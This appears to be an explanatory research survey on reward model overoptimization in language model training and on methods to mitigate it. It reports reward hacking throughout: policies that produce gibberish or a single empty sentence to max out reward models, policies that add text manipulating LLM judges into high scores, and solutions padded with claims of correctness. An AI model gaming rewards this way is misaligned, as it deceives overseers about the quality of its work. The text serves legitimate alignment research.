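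In the next stage, a language model acting as the policy writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation to get −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The policy then becomes less likely to write the first answer and more likely to write the last. The calculation uses only the scores, so if the last answer is a false activation, training reinforces it as strongly as a good answer with the same score.

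The standard version, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, also includes a KL penalty.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Researchers need a trusted measure of quality at many points during optimization to see when a policy stops improving, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

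They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and measured how far each had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
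- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, α reflects how quickly the gains come, and β reflects how quickly the losses build up. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance.

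Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples. Halving β would move the peak to d = 5 and double the gain there to 2.5, but reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats.

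Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted when they extended the search to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable, because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0 and so must fail near that point. Reinforcement learning also reached the same proxy score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimized.

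Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons gave a clear improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

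Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers leaving the range on which the proxies were reliable.

One prompt from the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many such prompts. The gold standard is itself a learned score and can rank a wrong answer above the right one, as it did with the pothole and the sponge.

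### What a KL penalty did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate its scores. When these judges gave scores without first writing out any reasoning, the policies trained on them went through the same rise and fall in gold score. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

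A penalty can still be useful, since stopping near the peak is much better than passing it. But the right penalty strength depends on where the peak lies, which is hard to know without a gold score.

### How general the curve is

Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so an answer counts as good to the extent that training has made it more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used three such methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and when the constraint on divergence was loose, the best models often appeared after only a quarter of the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement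 learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n.

They explain the decline with an example that has three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons, one favoring the first answer over the second and one the reverse. A policy that splits its choices evenly between those two answers fits the data as well as possible, but so does a policy that gives the third answer almost every time, because no comparison includes it. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, so there are many such gaps.

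The curve also appears with rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate set of hard health questions until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

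An imperfect score does not always produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n can never do harm with it. With other proxies, the true reward can fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

### The 2026 revision

The 2022 experiments left one practical question open. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

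√min(ln M, K).

They derived it from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so at most about 2pM of those answers are relevant to the prompt. Given the data, no other answer has an above-average expected reward. The policy can therefore do little better than choose the best of about 2pM answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). They show separately that the gain is at most σ√(2K), whatever the data. They also construct datasets and policies for which the gain is within a constant factor of the smaller limit.

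Under this law, returns on data diminish very quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%, and doubling it would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The law also suggests that the amount of optimization, K, should grow in step with ln M. Because the divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples.

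Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any level of optimization. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when label noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

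These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √ln M from ln M much less well. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √ln M fitted better when the labels were free of noise.

The derivation supports the law mostly by analogy. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside that comparison, but the test prompts were all new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalizing. The fraction p roughly represents their ability to generalize, and nobody has measured it.

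The 2022 formulas describe the whole curve for one reward model, including the fall after the peak, with a different α and β for each reward model. The 2026 law predicts how the height of the peak changes with data but does not describe the fall. Its tests covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers, which imitates ideal training with a KL penalty. Both methods can return only answers that the original model wrote. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the original, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

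### Answers with an overvalued attribute

A gold score can fall because the policy's answers have too much of a property that the reward model detects correctly but overvalues. Length is the best-known example. People often choose the longer of two answers, and reward models learn to do the same. The policy then writes longer answers, even to questions that need only a line.

Such attributes are fairly easy to test for. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the public leaderboard RewardBench 2. For school mathematics problems, they collected a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length and a correct one padded to nearly three times that length. If length had no effect, a reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without padding. Length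 affected all five models, but in different directions. An older model was close to chance on answers of normal length and did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Confidence had a similar effect. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models tended to score confident wrong answers above hedged ones, although the hedged ones would mislead a reader less. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to assign high scores to answers containing apologies.

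It is difficult to stop a reward model from overvaluing an attribute such as length, because the attribute often does accompany quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

A padded answer usually still answers the question, so it is not a false activation in the full sense. It has the intended property to some degree, but its score is too high. Overvalued attributes can also be easier to find than false activations. Developers can guess that a reward model overvalues length and test this with pairs of answers that differ in length, whereas a false activation may share no describable attribute with good answers.

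### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for false activations that no reader could mistake for an answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text that a reward model would score highly. Before scoring, they replaced each of the language model's tokens according to a fixed substitution, so even a fluent answer became nonsense. The search had access only to the reward model's scores, not to its weights or gradients.

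Their main target was the same Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight outputs for each. They ran the search with two different substitutions and compared the results with answers written by GPT-5 and with strings of random tokens:

| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
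|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish, one substitution | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, the other substitution | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The gibberish, a mix of repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gibberish's average lead of 26.3 points implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer it.

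A second reward model, built on Qwen3, also scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, though by a smaller margin. GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12, and the two kinds of gibberish averaged 16.86 and 14.81. Between 93% and 98% of the gibberish outputs scored higher than the corresponding answer.

Length alone does not explain the scores. Zhang and colleagues truncated outputs from one of the searches at various points and scored what remained. The average score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 by the full 2,048 tokens. The search had received scores only for complete outputs, so it had presumably found patterns that work as a whole.

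### Why random tokens score badly

Text does not get a high score just because it is unlike the reward model's training data. The Skywork model scored the random tokens very low, even though they are about as far from ordinary writing as the gibberish.

Drawing more random strings would not have helped much either. The best of eight averaged −2.33, about a point above the mean. If the scores for a prompt were roughly normal, their standard deviation would be well under a point, and the GPT-5 average would be more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. False activations must therefore be extremely rare among random strings, and finding them takes a search that can build on partial progress.

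Before training, the substituted text scored −18.15 on average, lower than random tokens, and about 1% of outputs beat GPT-5. Both figures rose during training until every output did. A weaker search can miss such inputs, which may be why Kwa and colleagues' gradient-guided search found nothing comparable in two other reward models.

### What the gibberish result means for ordinary training

This search differed from ordinary training in two ways: it had no KL penalty, and it remapped the tokens.

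A KL penalty would discourage gibberish. Suppose the original model gives each token of a 2,048-token output a probability of one in 100,000. A model that always produced that output would have a KL divergence of about 23,600 nats from the original, and a penalty of just over 0.001 points per nat would cancel the 26-point lead. The actual divergence could be several times lower, because repetitive text becomes easy to predict. But Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without a KL penalty, as did Liu and colleagues.

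The remapping probably matters more. An ordinary policy starts out writing fluent text and almost never produces a page of multilingual fragments, so there is almost never one to reward. The remapping removed this obstacle by turning everything the policy wrote into gibberish from the first step. An ordinary policy would have to reach the same result starting from fluent answers. Since the untrained gibberish scored −18, the intermediate text may well score much worse than the policy's current answers, and reinforcement learning discourages changes that lower the score. Scores could instead rise steadily through some series of partly garbled answers, but the experiment did not test this.

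Developers can also filter out obvious nonsense. *T1* (2025), which trains language models to reason, gives a reward of −1 to any answer that contains garbled characters, mixed languages or heavy repetition. A rule like this would presumably have caught most of the published gibberish.

The experiment therefore shows that a top-ranked reward model scores some false activations far above excellent answers, and that these can be found using only its scores. It is weak evidence that ordinary training would end in gibberish. A more likely danger is fluent but empty text, which a policy can easily learn to produce and a filter for garbled characters would miss.

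### Process reward models

That is roughly what happened with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them mainly to train and guide models that solve math problems. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested two families of them. The Skywork models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last step's score is the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest step score is the reward.

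They began by editing existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier should barely affect its score, and these edits changed the average by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But removing the question lowered the average by only 0.20 for a Skywork model and 0.07 for the Qwen model, even though whether a solution is correct depends on the question. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average by 0.78 for the Qwen model but only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

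They then used gradients to search for short strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, a 100-token string raised the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score only from 0.320 to 0.377 and slightly lowered the Qwen score.

Resistance to this search did not carry over to training. Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of that year's 30 problems. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy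 fell to zero.

The policy trained on the Qwen scores ended up writing only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake, so the lowest step score was perfect. This is a clear false activation. It needed no remapped tokens, because an ordinary language model often begins a solution with such a sentence, and training only had to make the policy stop after it.

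The policy trained on Skywork scores wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To find out what the reward model was responding to, the researchers had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the following year, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but correct solutions were too rare to account for most of it. This case is closer to an overvalued attribute, because the solutions did have the style and some of the content of competent work.

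The choice of task probably widened the gap between reward and accuracy. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy on easier problems might have gained in accuracy as well as reward, at least for a time. But if any policy happened to produce an empty sentence that earns the maximum reward, training would still reinforce it.

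### When the gold standard fails too

All experiments with a gold score rely on it to keep tracking quality when the proxy fails, but Liu and colleagues found a case where it did not. They trained some judges to give a score directly and others to write out their reasoning first, the latter partly by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. The two kinds of judge agreed with the gold standard to a fairly similar degree on ordinary answers, but they had very different effects when used to train policies. Policies trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, with no decline.

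The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to avoid the requested task and to add text that led the judge to give a high score. This worked on gpt-oss-120b, even though its instructions prohibited such manipulation, and on GPT-4.1, which the policies had never trained against. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

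The reasoning judges were useful only when they had learned from the gold standard's reasoning, so they probably shared its blind spots. A policy that exploits a shared blind spot raises both the judge's score and the gold standard's score, so the gap between them that normally reveals overoptimization doesn't appear.

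## Methods for keeping a learned reward accurate under optimization

Developers can limit how far a policy moves, combine several reward models, retrain a reward model on what the policy finds, vary the criteria it scores, or read the reward from a network that training cannot change. All of these have helped in experiments. How much they help depends largely on whether they add information the original reward model lacked.

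### Staying near familiar outputs

The simplest precaution is to keep the policy close to its starting point. A KL penalty does this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. In theory, a penalty of any strength can fail if the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed.

A KL penalty can also reduce performance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimized against single reward models trained on noisy labels. A penalty weight of 0.2 prevented the gold score from falling, but the policy performed significantly worse than it could have. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. The penalty also measures distance from the starting policy, whereas the reward model's training data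 often come from a different model.

Early stopping requires a way to tell when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model solved school math problems and then judged whether its own answers were correct. The more probability it gave to the answer "Yes", the higher its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then, the model was filling its solutions with claims that the answer had to be right. Stopping when accuracy peaked on validation problems avoided the collapse but left the evaluator just as easy to exploit. It also required known answers, which developers lack for most tasks where they need a learned reward.

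Conservative training at one stage may not prevent reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data amplified reward hacking when reasoning models were later trained online.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more exact way to keep a new policy close to a reference policy. It assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ arbitrarily. The method penalizes differences in how often the two policies visit each state and action, which worked better in the paper's experiments than penalizing differences in their choice of action.

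Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that is consistent with r and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Suppose that both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst possible remainder is lowest where the new policy goes much more often than the reference policy did. This gives a guarantee:

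true gain ≥ r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²).

E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward. χ² is calculated by taking the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state-action pair, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the reference policy's visits.

In the earlier best-of-n example, one candidate in 10,000 was a false activation with a score of 6 and a true value of 0, and the correlation between score and value was 0.998. A policy that always returned the false activation would have χ² = 9,999. Both terms on the right-hand side would be about 5.98, so the guaranteed gain would be zero, which equals the policy's actual gain.

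But an excellent output that was equally rare and also scored 6 would get the same guarantee of zero, because the formula depends only on the score, the rarity and r, which are the same for both outputs. Keeping the policy near familiar outputs generally excludes good but unusual outputs along with false activations.

The guarantee also depends on knowing r. Someone who checked 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs in the example would have a 90% chance of seeing no false activation, in which case they would measure a correlation of 1 and the penalty would vanish. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of r for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for a glucose monitoring simulation.

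Correlation does not constrain the reward in states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. This should keep the trained policy out of those states, but the method relies on a second learned network to estimate how unfamiliar each state is. When that network had too little training, policies still entered unvisited states, and more training greatly reduced these visits. In two environments, the network detected no unvisited states for any policy, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say that it may have failed to recognize rare events. The estimate of unfamiliarity is itself a learned feature, so it can be wrong about the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to detect.

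Across the tasks tested, the method achieved better worst-case returns than the 2024 method and remained competitive on true reward. The first result is unsurprising because the method optimizes the worst case. A broader test used 1,000 plausible true rewards sampled at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations, and the new policies had higher and less variable average returns.

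They also tried to make the method less cautious by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This improved the worst case among rewards of this form, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included other features.

### Ensembles and disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same output. If the models make different mistakes, an output that one of them scores too high should get lower scores from the others.

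The scores can be combined in several ways. Suppose five reward models score a false activation 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all score a good answer 3. Taking the mean favors the false activation, by 4 to 3, but taking the lowest score favors the good answer, by 3 to 2. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is 16 for the false activation and 0 for the good answer, so a multiplier of 0.5 gives −4 and 3, which also favors the good answer.

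Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with a gold reward model, in a setup similar to Gao and colleagues'. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one set of runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. The gold score did not fall under the two cautious rules, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

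Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but preventing it also required a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it did not notably reduce performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining differed more than half the time in which of 16 answers they ranked best. Reward models made from the same pretrained model had more errors in common.

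Ensembles of reward models with varied pretraining worked better. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Quality could still fall under reinforcement learning. The decline was clearer in scores from a judge that had not been trained on the same preference data, which suggests that the main evaluator shared some of the reward models' errors.

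All the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to several of the same flaws. In one set of preference data, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the trained model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

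Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble does not reveal errors they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can indicate uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples, yet be overconfident on inputs far from all the training examples. If longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, every model may extrapolate that trend to summaries far longer than any it was trained on.

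### Why shared errors survive

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the problem by dividing each judge's error into two parts. Judge j gives an answer the score

quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error common to all judges and uⱼ is the judge's own. If these errors are independent of one another, the average of J judges has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

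while the expected disagreement among them is

Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

If the error shared by all judges, c, and each judge's independent error, u, both have a variance of 0.5, the error variance is 1 for one judge, 0.6 for the average of five and 0.505 for the average of 100. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5. The shared error does not affect how much the judges disagree, so they can agree closely on a badly wrong score.

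Averaging the scores of several judges reduces error, but a search can still exploit the error that remains. If the average's errors have variance v and sufficiently light tails, the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v ln K). If each judge's errors have variance 1 and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, this limit for K = 1,000 is about 3.7 with one judge, 2.9 with five and 2.6 with infinitely many.

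No statistic computed from the judges' scores can correct an error that all the judges share. If all five judges give an answer a 6, the answer could be worth 6, or it could be worth 0 and every judge could have overrated it by 6. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of quality other than the scores.

If the audit's outside measure of quality contains random noise, the noise looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. Two measures with independent noise would solve this, but these are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models as measures of quality, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

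Tests on real judges show a modest benefit from ensembles. In one audit, four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct for only 10%. Using the best single judge, chosen in advance, gave 7.5%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than the plain average. The small model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

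*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also concludes that adding unbiased reward models to an ensemble brings the expected gold reward of a policy trained against it closer to the best achievable. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one that maximizes their biased average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single reward with a probability distribution and deriving the penalty for uncertainty from it. This may improve on hand-picked rules, but an error common to all the sources used to estimate the distribution will not appear as uncertainty.

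In the math experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, adding three evaluators from other developers to the model's self-evaluation made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse. The policy again found formulaic solutions that most evaluators accepted even though their answers were wrong.

The researchers got better results when they returned to self-evaluation and included the correct answer in a small share of the evaluation prompts. When 10% of the prompts included it, accuracy stayed stable during long training, and at 1% accuracy declined only slightly. This is encouraging for tasks where someone can reliably check a few cases. The method does not help with properties that nobody can check, or with false activations that the checkers also accept.

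### Retraining on what the optimizer finds

A fixed reward model keeps making the same mistake however often the policy exploits it. Retraining can correct the mistake if the training data includes the policy's new outputs with correct labels.

Robotics researchers developed an early version for success classifiers, networks that estimate whether an observation shows a completed task. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, start with examples of the desired outcome, such as images of it. Their method then repeats three steps:

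1. Run the current policy and collect the states it reaches.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the success examples from those states.
3. Update the policy to increase the estimated probability of success.

If the policy finds a state that falsely activates the goal feature, that state becomes a negative example in the next round and its score falls. No one has to anticipate or label the mistake.

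The difficulty is that real successes by the policy also become negative examples. Fu and colleagues handle this by giving the classifier the form

D = p / (p + π),

where π is the probability of the policy's action and p is the learned quantity that serves as the reward. When the policy's behavior matches the examples, the best classifier outputs 1/2, because it cannot tell the two apart. A real success therefore does not have to score close to zero.

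Retraining can still lower the scores of successes that look unlike the examples. If every example shows a diamond on a table, a diamond on the floor is easy to distinguish from them, so training will lower its score. Retraining also cannot repair a feature collision unless it changes the encoder.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) instead asks a person to label some of the states the robot reaches. The person can then label a success in an unfamiliar position as positive, and does not need to supply a full set of failures in advance. The method also reduces exploitation of the classifier, but only for errors the person can see, so it does not help with cases like the hovering robot hand.

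For language models, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for a reward model's mistakes by training a separate policy to write answers that get a high score from that model and a very low score from a second one. The method then selects answers on which the two reward models disagree much more than they usually do on the ordinary model's answers, and uses them as adversarial data.

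An adversarial policy can be trained to search for answers on which two reward models disagree. This finds mistakes before the main policy does, without human labels. But the method uses disagreement to decide which answers are bad, so it misses answers that both reward models overrate. It also finds only answers that the adversarial policy can learn to write. Retraining image classifiers on fooling images had a similar limit, because the next search found new images that fooled them.

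### A reward model that follows the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a form of retraining that takes less compute. R2M keeps most of the reward model frozen and adds a small component that combines the reward model's features with the policy's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. As training goes on, R2M gives this combined signal more weight.

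After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-reward answer to each prompt, treated as preferred, with the lowest-reward answer, treated as rejected, and trains the added component and the final read-out on these pairs. Answers to the same prompt tend to become more alike, so a second training term widens the differences between their scores.

In one experiment, the policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the starting reward model was the Skywork model that gave gibberish high scores. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 29.5% with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 32.0% with updates to only the read-out, without the policy's hidden states, and 35.6% with R2M. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

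Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit, so they seem to contain useful information. However, R2M gets no new judgments of quality during training. If the highest-scoring answer is a false activation, the update treats it as the preferred answer and can strengthen the error. Higher win rates at the end of training do not show what would happen under much stronger optimization, and held-out preferences are a weak test of unusual outputs.

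### Varying the criteria

Rubrics let developers change the reward without retraining a judge. *Rubric Dropout* was a response to training runs like the medical one described earlier, in which the gold score fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

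One way to keep a learned reward accurate under optimization is to ignore a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. Tests always use the full rubric.

Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.5. But the first lead is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The training signal is therefore steadier for broad improvements than for a trick that satisfies one criterion.

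The results below are for policies with 8 billion parameters, averaged over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the gold judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: gold score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: gold score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
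| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline in the gold score but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. The advantage remained when training continued for two full passes through the data. On the medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

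Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit raises this to 50%. This version improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

The example also shows why dropout cannot eliminate exploitation. A trick that satisfies one criterion still earns a positive reward on average, so training can reinforce it. Dropout also leaves the judge's verdict on each criterion unchanged, so an answer that makes the judge wrongly mark most criteria as met will score well whichever ones remain.

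### Reading the reward from frozen features

The methods so far mostly treat the reward model as a separate judge of finished outputs. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead take the reward from features that a language model already computes. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in long answers by Gemma 3 12B.

One method uses probes, which are small read-outs trained to detect a concept in a network's features. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, supplied the training labels. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context and writes a suitable response.

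Two more probes then estimate whether a retraction or correction has resolved the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by readability and relevance ratings, which the original Gemma model gives in text, so a response that satisfies the probes still earns a low reward if Gemma rates it as unreadable or off topic.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections directly resolving false claims.

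Much of the benefit came from monitoring and correcting answers during use. The reduction was 31% when corrections were not inserted into the ongoing answer. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections.

At test time, the monitoring probes caught 56% of the policy's hallucinations. The policy corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% improperly.

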